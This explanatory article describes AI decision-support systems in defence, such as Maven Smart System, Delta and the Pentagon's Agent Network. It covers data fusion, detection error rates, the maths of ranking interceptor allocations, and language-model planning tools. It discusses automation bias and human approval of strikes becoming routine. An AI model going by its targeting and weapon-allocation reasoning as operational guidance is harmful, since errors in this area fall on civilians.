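# Real-time AI decision support in defence and the race to field it first

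## What real-time military decision support is

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather data, interpret it and propose actions, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to combine drone video, radar tracks, intelligence reports and the positions of their own units, and to suggest a response to a commander while there is still time to act on it. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the US military. Ukraine uses Delta, Israel uses Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own systems. The usual argument for buying them, and for buying them quickly, is decision advantage, the claimed benefit of deciding faster or better than an opponent.

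Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace this general kind of software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees that programmers wrote by hand. Developers now train separate models on large amounts of data for tasks such as picking out tanks in live video and sorting intercepted messages. Vendors also advertise large language models, which answer questions and draft text in ordinary language, for turning the results into briefings.

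### The six functions

These systems have no agreed definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), give the most usable one in *Beyond Targeting*. They list six functions and expect a system to perform all of them. Suppose a drone films an enemy rocket launcher at the edge of a wood, and an officer at a corps headquarters has to decide how the artillery should respond.

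The software *ingests* the drone's video, weather data, intelligence reports and the position and ammunition of every friendly battery, and keeps them in one continuously updated store. It then *generates* information suited to each user. The officer learns that the object is probably a launcher, that it is urgent, and which two batteries are best placed to hit it. From the same data, a supply planner would get a warning about which battery is about to run out of shells. The *enable* function lets the officer build a display to suit the job, such as a map of launchers within range of a loaded battery, without needing a programmer. Once the officer approves a strike, the software *automates* the paperwork by writing the fire order in the correct format. It *shares* the launcher's position with the neighbouring division, and sends an allied brigade a version without the details that the ally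 is not cleared to see. It also *interfaces* with the Army's existing artillery control system, so the order can be entered without anyone retyping the coordinates.

Only some of this is what most people would think of as AI. Much of the rest is software for bringing data together, which matters a great deal. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that before these tools his people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. His interview is quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to extending such software to ammunition supply and air planning is data that sits in individual units' spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides.

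### The kill chain and the OODA loop

Military writers describe the work that this software supports in two ways. The kill chain is the sequence of steps taken against a single target, from finding and identifying it, through choosing a response, to striking it and assessing the result. The OODA loop, by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, describes decision-making in general as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which starts again with whatever the action has changed. Orienting means turning raw observations into an understanding of the situation.

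Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, walked through the kill chain in a public demonstration of Maven Smart System in March 2026. A user clicks on an object that a computer-vision model has flagged in a video feed, which turns it into a "detection" and moves it into a workflow. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects on the same screen. Stanley said people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

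| Kill chain | OODA loop | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Observe | Takes in sensor feeds and flags objects | Checks the flags |
| Identify | Orient | Compares the object with other reports and suggests a priority | Confirms what it is |
| Choose a response | Decide | Lists and ranks units that could strike | Picks one, or none |
| Strike | Act | Writes and sends the order | Approves the order; a crew carries it out |
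| Assess | Observe again | Brings in fresh imagery of the target | Judges the result |

Wood and colleagues place decision support in the first three phases of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, mostly in observing and orienting, and then in ranking options for the person who decides. That is too narrow for Maven Smart System, because two of its six functions, automating orders and interfacing with weapon control systems, belong to the "act" phase and account for a large part of the time saved.

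### Advice and autonomous weapons

With a decision support system, a person chooses which targets to engage, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and engages them by itself. US commanders insist on this difference. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote in March 2026, during the campaign against Iran, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

Decision support systems are distinct from autonomous weapons because they go wrong differently. The worry with an autonomous weapon is that it will misidentify something when nobody is in a position to stop it, whereas with decision support a person can step in but might not. For this reason, Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that people should stop debating "military AI" as if it were one thing.

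The line between advising and deciding blurs when approval becomes routine. If an officer approves two hundred recommendations in a shift, spends a few seconds on each, and rejects none, the system is formally advisory, but the results are the same as if the software had fired the weapons itself a few seconds sooner. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without enough checking is commonly called automation bias. Wood and colleagues list it among the standard objections to decision support, along with action bias (a preference for doing something over waiting) and the worry that people lose the ability to "meaningfully control" the systems they supervise. Nothing on the screen changes when an organisation crosses this line, so an outsider would need records of how long operators took and how often they rejected recommendations to detect it.

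The same drift can happen at the level of an institution. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said that a platform that generates targets for people to review is fundamentally different from one that a military runs its targeting on. The official expected that Maven Smart System could, in theory, move from the first use to the second, and called this "a big deal".

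### How fast is real time?

Real time here means fast enough for the output to affect events still under way. How fast that is depends on the events.

For an air-defence crew, "real-time" means within seconds. A cruise missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in a little over a minute, and the interceptor needs part of that minute for its own flight. In the time that remains, the crew wants to know which objects in the air are threats and which friendly units can reach them.

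A targeting cell, the team in a headquarters that turns detections into strikes, works in minutes because its targets are often things that will drive off, like the rocket launcher in the wood. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Maven has cut the time between a sensor's detection and a strike from hours to minutes or less. Most of the publicity is about this use.

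The US military plans its air campaigns on a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, commanders settle their objectives between 72 and 60 hours before the flying starts, staffs develop and rank targets until 36 hours before, and planners match targets to weapons and weapons to aircraft until 18 hours before. Then they write the Air Tasking Order, the document that assigns every mission for a 24-hour period. Each aircraft may also need an escort, a tanker for refuelling and a radio plan, and a change to one of these can disrupt several others. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the strike. One of the two authors saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

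Planners hold back a few aircraft for targets that turn up unexpectedly, a practice known in doctrine as dynamic targeting. But this works badly when dozens of targets suddenly become urgent a day or two ahead. For planners, real time would mean being able to rewrite tomorrow's order with today's information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could do much of that, since assigning aircraft to targets resembles the routing problem that parcel companies solve every day. They found no existing tool that manages the whole cycle. The "hours to minutes" figure should therefore not be read as applying to air campaigns in general, because a targeting cell can settle on a target in minutes and still depend on an aircraft scheduled days before.

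### From Aegis to Maven

Militaries used computers to help make fast decisions well before modern AI. In the 1980s the US fielded two air-defence systems, Aegis on warships and Patriot on land. Both contained expert systems, which are programs that follow rules written by specialists. Depending on the mode operators chose, Aegis and Patriot could either advise their crews or engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

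The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with the more modest aim of getting software to detect, tag and track objects in drone video. American drones were recording far more of it than analysts could watch. Stanley, who led the project some years later, said that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours get tired and miss things. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including the models that recognise targets. Maven Smart System is the platform on which users see those models' output alongside other information.

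The platform took shape in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which first tested it in August 2020 without much success. By 2022 it was central to how the corps chose targets. It became famous for the claim that about 20 people using it could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That claim deserves some caution because it compares peacetime exercises with a war. CSIS traces it to an assessment of the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024.

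In 2022 the Pentagon split Maven between two bodies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the Maven Smart System licences and ran the system's text-based functions. The agency's share became a program of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget, on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). Maven seems to have received this status twice because of the split.

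Palantir won its first contract for Maven Smart System in May 2024. The contract was worth $480 million over five years and initially covered five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

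### The March 2026 decision and what came of it

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo directing the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. That status gives the system its own budget line and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and moved the imagery agency's responsibilities for the platform to the digital and AI office.

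He tied the decision to CJADC2, or Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the US aim of linking sensors, commanders and weapons across all services and allies. AI-enabled decision-making was to be its "cornerstone". Progress is hard to measure because CJADC2 is a goal rather than a product. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and was not tracking it against concrete goals. Sixteen months later, sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the department had still disclosed very little about near-term progress. The budget request for fiscal 2027 nonetheless included more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven Smart System.

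Probasco, who has studied the platform for years, told DefenseScoop that the armed services do not take training and maintenance seriously until something is a program of record. But she thought the platform had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure", and wondered whether its new formal status would squash what made it popular.

The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Use therefore rose about two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. Mazol credited the war with Iran for the latest increase, but that explanation is doubtful, or at least incomplete, because the war may have sustained a trend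 that was already there. The counts also don't distinguish people who use the platform to choose targets from those who use it to check on spare parts.

Access has kept widening since. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts. Allies are adopting Maven too. NATO (2026) announced that its version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. At the end of November, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed its own contract.

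It is less clear whether Maven Smart System is formally a program of record yet. The September deadline has passed, but on 24 November Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still described the move as something the leadership had directed and did not report it complete. An anonymous source told her that the platform's program director, whose appointment had become public only in August, no longer held the job. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who did. On 13 November, the Pentagon had also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change follows an executive order that directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and it reflects no new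 technology.

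## How sensor data becomes a picture of the battlefield

Before an AI decision support system can propose a response to a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood, it has to detect the launcher. It takes in feeds from many sensors, converts them to a common format and picks out objects. It then works out which reports concern the same object and adds any information about that object from older databases. Engineers call this process data fusion. The officer sees the result as a map, and all the software's later recommendations depend on it.

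### From separate feeds to one format

US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 separate data sources into Maven Smart System in 2024, according to the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS cites. The number has grown since. Some of the sources are sensors, such as drone cameras, ground radar and synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Others are intercepted signals and written reports. Maven can also use location data from mobile phones and social media posts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from 2024.

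Sensors collect more data than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that troops in Ukraine add more than 8 million objects to the Delta combat system's map every month, and that the system carries over 75,000 video streams a day.

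Many sensors use their own data formats, so their output can't be combined directly. The usual workaround, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes in *Defense Command and Control* (2025), is for an analyst to turn from screen to screen and retype the data into yet another system. The military calls this the "swivel chair" method.

Fusion software replaces the analyst's retyping with a converter for each feed. A radar gives a distance and direction from its antenna. A drone camera gives a patch of pixels, which the software must combine with the drone's location, the camera's angle and the height of the ground to get a position. The converters turn both into the same map coordinates, match their timestamps to the same clock, and translate each system's name for a launcher into a shared one. Small errors at this stage carry through to all later stages. If the camera's heading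 is off by one degree, an object ten kilometres away is plotted about 175 metres from its true position, which could put the launcher on the wrong side of a village.

### Finding and labelling objects

A computer-vision model learns from images in which people have marked and named the objects. In each new frame, it draws a box around every object it detects and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The software shows only boxes that score above a threshold. If operators lower the threshold, they find more objects, such as launchers, but also get more false alarms.

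Change detection instead compares a new image with earlier ones of the same place and marks what has changed, so it can reveal newly arrived vehicles at a base without identifying them. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), regards both techniques as mature and argues that the problem is now adoption. But she points out that targeting demands more than general analysis does. An analyst following a build-up of forces may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, two related Russian models.

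Such fine distinctions require many carefully labelled images and negative examples, which are pictures of things that resemble the target, such as a lorry loaded with pipes. Project Maven had trouble getting either. Manson, who has written a history of the project, told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old drone footage but couldn't use it. Volunteers from the armed services did the first labelling, but their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then did the job with mixed results, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

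### Matching reports and adding records

Several sensors may report the same launcher, so the software has to decide whether the reports concern one vehicle or several. Suppose a drone detects a launcher at 10:00, and six minutes later an intercepted radio signal suggests a launcher 400 metres away. The software compares that gap with the error in the two measurements. If the drone's estimate of the launcher's position is accurate to 30 metres and the intercept's to 300, the combined error is about 300 metres (the square root of 30² plus 300²). An error of that size could easily produce a 400-metre gap, so the two reports probably concern one vehicle.

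If both positions were accurate to within 30 metres, the combined error would be 42 metres, and the gap between them would be more than nine times that. Either there are two launchers or the first one has moved. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers four kilometres in six minutes, so it could easily have moved that far. To tell these cases apart, the software needs other evidence, such as the direction of travel or a single image that shows both vehicles.

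If the software mistakes two launchers for one, nobody looks for the second. If it counts one launcher as two, the artillery may waste a missile on an empty field. A wrong match can also move a label from one object to another, so that a lorry driving past the wood is labelled as the launcher.

Once the software has identified an object, such as a launcher, it adds information from existing records, including the enemy unit that the launcher probably belongs to and any protected sites nearby. These records can be far older than the video. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that air planners keep the target list and the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack, in spreadsheets and slides. Classification rules and poor communications often force different headquarters to edit separate copies. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list, another may keep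 planning from a copy that lists it as a target. An outdated record led to the strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 campaign against Iran.

### What the user sees

Maven outlines potential targets on the map in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that large language models can also go through thousands of detections in the same data and identify patterns over time.

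The map doesn't show much of how it was produced. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who had little insight into why the software had flagged the objects on his screen. The map can also hide the age of its data. A yellow box from live video and a blue outline from a survey several years old look equally certain unless the display also shows their dates.

### Missed objects and false alarms

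A detector can miss a launcher or flag something that isn't one. Engineers measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. These are the system's best-known accuracy figures, but they are now dated and don't show how much of the gap came from missed objects and how much from wrong labels. They were still an improvement on the project's first deployment, in Somalia. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, notes that more than half of the detections there were wrong. Even then, during one raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom every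 human screener had missed.

No newer comparable American figure seems to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's models as having "high accuracy". The agency has also begun to accredit models against formal criteria for accuracy and reliability, and MeriTalk reports that two have passed.

Ukraine publishes more. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that its Avengers software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in Delta's video. The developers train such models on 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. Digital State UA, a Ukrainian government site, gave the same 70 percent in 2025, along with a detection time as short as 2.2 seconds. Either the detection rate has stayed flat while the data grew, or nobody has updated the number. The 70 percent figure also measures only recall, so the software could still overwhelm its users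 with false alarms.

Avengers probably analyses only a small part of the video as well. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* (2026) reports that a system trained on Avengers data analyses over 100,000 drone streams a month. Delta carries more than two million a month. If a stream means the same thing in both counts, the software analyses about one in twenty.

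### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends on how rare the target is as well as on how good the detector is. In an invented example, a region contains 10,000 vehicles and other objects, of which 100 are rocket launchers. The detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 2 percent of everything else. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other objects, so only 31 percent of the 288 flags the officer receives are right.

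Writing the same calculation as odds makes it easier to see the effect of more evidence. Before any flag, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector is 45 times as likely to flag a launcher as to flag anything else (90 percent divided by 2 percent), so a flag raises the odds to 45 to 99, or a 31 percent chance. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the object, the odds are multiplied by 45 again, to about 20 to 1. This means that 95 percent of the objects flagged by both sensors are launchers.

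This improvement also means missing some launchers that the first sensor found, because the second sensor doesn't detect them all. A commander who needs to find every launcher might prefer to act on a flag from either sensor and accept many more false alarms.

| When the software raises a flag | Launchers found, out of 100 | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sensor detects a launcher | 90 | 198 | 31% |
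| Either sensor does | 99 | 392 | 20% |
| Both sensors do | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Both do, but half of the first sensor's false flags are decoys that look real to both | 81 | 91 | 47% |

The last row shows how much depends on the sensors being independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't make the same error by the other more likely. Two cameras looking at the same convincing decoy are likely to make the same mistake. Pairing a camera with a heat sensor reduces that risk, unless the decoy is also heated. Fusion can also count the same observation twice. If a brigade watches the drone's video and sends in a written report of a launcher, the software may treat the report as confirmation of the video, although both come from one camera.

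The share of flags that are correct also depends on the mix of objects. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, 83 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A test on a range full of military vehicles is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform behind the front, where most vehicles are civilian.

In two other cases, most of what a detection system flagged was wrong. The University of Maryland describes a model that maps artillery craters in satellite images of eastern Ukraine. It found 67 percent of the cratered area, but only 39 percent of the area it marked was cratered. In Roseville, California, police checked 1,427 alerts from cameras that read number plates to look for stolen or wanted cars. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), 71 percent of the alerts were wrong. This is probably partly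 because few passing cars are stolen, but an out-of-date list of stolen cars would have the same effect.

People can reject the software's false detections, but they usually never see the objects it misses. Pierson wants software to make the first pass by default, with manual scanning only where someone can justify it. This is hard to argue with, given the volume of imagery. But a force that adopts her proposal would also have to search a random sample of images by hand, or it wouldn't know what its detectors were missing.

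### New terrain, weather and decoys

These rates hold only for conditions like those in which engineers measured them. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used, and it has caused serious trouble for Maven. Maven's developers began with drone footage from the Middle East and East Africa. Once the algorithms worked well enough in deserts, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower.

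Detection scores fell again in Ukraine, to between 10 and 30 percent. The models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made them useless for judging whether a strike had worked. The US gathered new satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its vendors retrain the algorithms. The scores began to recover, but this took time. Manson considers the delay critical because a military that relies on AI for speed needs it most in the opening days of a war.

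This evidence casts some doubt on Pierson's view that the technology is mature. She may well be right about change detection, which depends less on identifying what has changed. But a military with years of experience identifying targets in one region could still start almost from scratch in another. The US has been collecting images of Chinese vessels since 2023 to avoid this problem in a war over Taiwan. Its software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. Some boats carry only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

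Confidence scores offer little protection against an image classifier's mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can give wrong labels with high confidence, and that the military generally lacks tools to detect such failures automatically. They add that a model trained on sharp images may do badly if only blurry ones are available in combat.

Opponents, unlike terrain and weather, change on purpose. They can add armour to a vehicle, cover it with netting or put out inflatable copies, and they will repeat whatever works. Digital State UA says Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but it gives no separate success rate for camouflaged vehicles. Pierson proposes continuous retraining, but the Pentagon's approval process tends to freeze a model in the version that passed, and classification rules often keep developers from seeing the images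 they need to update it.

### Old and unreachable data

Better detectors wouldn't help with information that never reaches the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the programs. In their example, a target requires four long-range missiles, and the software finds a squadron with two suitable F-35s and two available pilots. But pilots need a specific qualification to use this missile, and the record of who holds it is in the squadron's own files, so somebody has to contact the squadron and ask.

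Over the past twenty years, the US military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units in near-real time. It has made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks, drivers and spare parts. A commander may therefore have more recent data on the enemy's launchers than on his own shells. The people who hold the supply data have some reason to guard it, because others might misread it or find errors in it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the Pentagon to catalogue its data and open up access to it. The Pentagon had already committed to common data standards in a review twenty years earlier.

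The CSET finding is based on two planning tasks, ammunition supply and air operations, that depend mostly on data about friendly forces. Recognition is still a serious limit when the task is spotting enemy vehicles. Access to data matters there too, because developers can't retrain a model on images they aren't allowed to see.

GAO found the same problem across CJADC2. Its auditors spoke to all 11 combatant commands and concluded that, six years into the effort, the services were pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals". A senior Air Force official told them that people now largely regard the original slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic.

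Many of the barriers that GAO lists have nothing to do with AI. Contractors use proprietary interfaces that make it hard to connect systems. Intelligence agencies often don't share their data with the wider military. Staff mark information as off limits to foreigners, and the marking is hard to remove later, even from a database that matters for cooperation with Britain and Australia. Allies add their own restrictions. If Australia and Japan have no agreement to share data with each other, the US can't put them on the same network, whatever it has agreed with each of them.

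CJADC2's leaders told GAO that such problems were outside their remit, and officials knew of nobody working on several of them. GAO recommended a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a proper effort to identify and remove the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations and partly accepted the first, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of programmes could serve as the framework once it matured.

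When the military does connect its data, it can benefit immediately. Planners at Central Command used to collect information from operations and logistics staff separately and combine it in documents and slides. After the Pentagon's digital and AI office linked the operations and logistics systems, planners could see right away whether supplies would support a plan and adjust it then.

The Pentagon now wants to do this much more widely. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports a budget request to move beyond "fragmented" deployments and bring command software together on "a single pane of glass" within a year. That would save a lot of retyping, but it wouldn't correct a no-strike entry that nobody has reviewed or remove the marking that keeps an ally from reading it.

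## How the software generates and ranks options

Once the launcher is on the map, the officer needs to know what to do about it. Military staffs call a detailed plan for this a course of action, which sets out the forces involved and what each one does, when and how. Software generates these options by discarding what is impossible, searching through combinations of what remains, scoring each one and listing the highest-scoring first. Computers have long been good at the search, but scoring is harder because somebody has to decide in advance what matters and how much.

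### Constraints and combinations

The software rules out most possible responses immediately. A howitzer with a range of 30 kilometres cannot hit a target 35 kilometres away. A jet may be close enough but short of fuel, and a missile that needs twelve minutes to prepare and arrive will probably miss a launcher that drives off after ten. Other units are already busy. The software also excludes options that would break rules, such as a ban on artillery fire near a village.

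The remaining options are usually combinations rather than single weapons. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the US Air Force's experiments with this kind of software, on a bomber that could attack from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs its own support, such as refuelling or suppressing air defences. Five routes, four refuelling plans, three ways to suppress the air defences and six start times give 360 combinations to compare.

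Maven's figures for time to strike, distance and fuel don't rank the options by themselves, because a ranking also requires a judgement about how many minutes of delay are worth a tonne of fuel. Air defence is the clearest example of this problem, because mathematicians have studied it since the 1950s and the calculations are short.

### Four interceptors and three missiles

Suppose three missiles are heading for an air base, a power station and a warehouse. Two batteries have two interceptors each, and every interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying the missile it engages. The staff have valued the air base at 100, the power station at 60 and the warehouse at 20.

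Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard formula. For each missile, the software multiplies the value at stake by the chance that every interceptor misses, and then adds up the results:

expected loss = Σ vᵢ × (1 − p)^xᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of site i, p is the chance that one interceptor succeeds, and xᵢ is the number of interceptors sent at the missile heading for that site. One interceptor leaves a 30 percent chance that the missile gets through, and two leave 9 percent.

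There are 15 ways to divide four identical interceptors among three missiles. The western battery can't reach the warehouse missile in time, which rules out the three options that send more than two interceptors at it. The software scores the other twelve. With the staff's values, these four come out best:

| Interceptors for air base / power station / warehouse | Expected loss, warehouse worth 20 | Expected loss, warehouse worth 10 | Chance of stopping all three |
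|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 / 1 | 33.0 | 30.0 | 45% |
| 2 / 2 / 0 | 34.4 | 24.4 | 0% |
| 3 / 1 / 0 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 0% |
| 1 / 2 / 1 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 45% |

The software ranks the first option higher if the warehouse is assigned a value of 20. If someone lowers that value to 10, it ranks the second option higher, and nobody fires at the third missile. The ranking switches at 18. Since the missiles and batteries are the same in both cases, the recommendation to leave the warehouse undefended depends entirely on a number that a person typed in, perhaps months earlier and perhaps without knowing that a night shift works there.

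Norkin also describes other goals, each of which can change the ranking. If the software subtracts 15 points for every interceptor fired, the best plan keeps one in reserve and leaves the warehouse undefended. If the commander insists on at least a 95 percent chance of saving the air base, it needs three interceptors, which again leaves none for the warehouse. If the goal is to maximise the chance of stopping all three missiles, the 2/2/0 plan falls from second place to last.

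A battery that fires one interceptor, checks the result and fires again only after a miss has the same 91 percent chance of success as one that fires two at once, but it uses an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of two. Faster software can therefore save ammunition if it leaves enough time for the second shot.

An officer who sees only the ranked list won't know that the top two plans are almost tied, or that a small change to one value would reverse them. The software could easily show both facts. Showing them matters more than finding the exact optimum, because a difference of 1.4 points means little when the values are rough guesses.

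### Larger problems and legal rules

With ten interceptors and ten missiles, there are ten billion ways to give each interceptor a target, so practical software uses shortcuts. Norkin takes logarithms, which turn the multiplied chances of missing into sums, and then approximates the remaining curve with short straight lines. Standard planning software can solve the resulting problem, and the user can choose how closely the lines follow the curve. Other methods let each interceptor "bid" for targets, which works with poor communications but may not find the best plan.

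The software can treat a legal rule as a constraint or as a penalty. It deletes every option that breaks a constraint, but a penalty only lowers an option's ranking, so the option can still come first if its target is valuable enough. A ban on attacking hospitals should be a constraint.

Expected civilian deaths from an attack on a military target are harder to handle, because the law of war requires commanders to weigh them against the military advantage. The US military has used approval thresholds. Drinkall (2025) recounts in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with an estimated 30 civilian deaths needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. A program can reliably apply such a threshold but can't improve the estimate of deaths.

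The choice of goal also affects plans for ground combat. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that software built to maximise enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition.

### What large language models add

Large language models let an officer ask for options in ordinary language instead of filling in a form. In a preview of planned features that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several courses of action and selects one to develop on the same screen. According to CSIS, Maven Smart System now has language-model tools for searching documents that users upload and asking questions about them, and for building assistants that draw on an organisation's data.

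Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that Scale AI leads with Microsoft and Anduril, aims to use language models to draft operations plans and orders, and to play out each course of action in simulated wargames. Patterns that the models find in past detections could also help a planner guess where a launcher will be tomorrow. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is one official's estimate, and it doesn't cover whether the targets were correct.

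Language models can also do the ranking. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, tried this because they consider the weights in conventional scores "brittle and scenario-dependent". The two German Aerospace Center engineers simulated ten interceptors defending three sites against ten incoming targets. At each step, their program sent the distances, closing speeds and priorities to a small OpenAI model, which returned a list of interceptor-target pairings within one to two seconds. The program retried if the answer was malformed and switched to a conventional solver after repeated failures. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, and conventional methods did about as well.

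This is weak evidence that a language model can replace the score. The test used only one scenario, in which the targets flew straight. The prompt also instructed the model to keep the previous pairings unless a change was clearly better, and the program could take its first pairings from a conventional solver. If it did, a model that just copied its input might also have succeeded.

The method still depended on human judgements, since the example prompt rated the three sites 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and included a preference for short distances. An engineer can use a formula to work out that the ranking changes when the warehouse is worth 18, but would have to run the problem through a language model many times to find that point, and that point might move when someone rewords the prompt. It would be more sensible for the language model to turn the officer's request into a well-formed problem, an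 ordinary solver to rank the options, and the language model to explain the result.

### AI agents and the Agent Network

An AI agent can keep working on a task through many steps, use other programs and report when it finds something, whereas an ordinary assistant waits for a question. In one example from Palantir, software loads drone detections into an agent, which recommends what to do next.

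The Pentagon announced a much larger version, the Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and return "clearly presented options" to commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The named contractors are Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. Perez reports in MeriTalk that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

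The release also states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves every decision to commanders. A person does give the order, but an agent that scans thousands of reports and presents five options has already filtered out others. The commander can reject any of the five but can't easily ask for one that the agent left out. In the launcher example, the officer noticed a launcher and asked what could hit it. With the Agent Network, software may flag the target and propose the response in the same message.

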